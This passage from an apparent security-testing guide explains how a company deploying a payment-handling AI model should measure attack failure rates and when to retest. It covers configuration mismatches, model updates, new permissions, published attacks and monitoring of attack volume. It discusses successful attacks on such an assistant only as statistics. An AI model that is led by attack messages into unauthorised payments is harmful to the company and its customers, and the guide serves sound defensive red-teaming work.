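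**Testing a different configuration from the one in use.** The failure rate changes when testers send the same messages through the live product with payments disabled. It is easy to test the wrong configuration by accident. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Some published results also describe configurations that aren't for sale. Anthropic's browser test includes results for Claude Cowork without probes, but the product always uses them. The company should save the model version, instructions, tools and filter settings with every test run and compare them with the live assistant's.

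### When to test or estimate again

| Event | What it may change | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions, tool or filter setting | Failure rates | All the tests, including legitimate messages |
| Higher payment limit or new permission | Loss per success | Pass marks, then tests of the new action |
| Published attack or criminal tool that works on the same model | Number of optimised attacks, and failure rates | The range and the optimised tests |
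| Confirmed loss at a company with a similar assistant | Any of the three | The estimate for that grade, then its tests |
| Monthly count outside the expected range | Number of attacks | The range and the pass mark |

A new model needs a full retest even if its developer reports that it is safer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and it covers approvals and instructions written for earlier models. An approval rule that worked with the old model may not work the same way with the new one.

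The range for generic attacks, 2,000 to 10,000 messages a year, is about 170 to 830 a month, so a month with 1,500 would be a reason to revise the estimate. The company can't monitor optimised attacks this way because it may not recognise them, so it should also repeat the optimised tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Gray Swan ran six rounds of its competition in less than a year, which suggests new attacks appear often enough to justify this schedule.

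Each repeat should include some of the old messages and some new ones. If the failure rate rises, the company can run the new messages on the previous version of the assistant to find out whether the assistant has become weaker or the attacks stronger.
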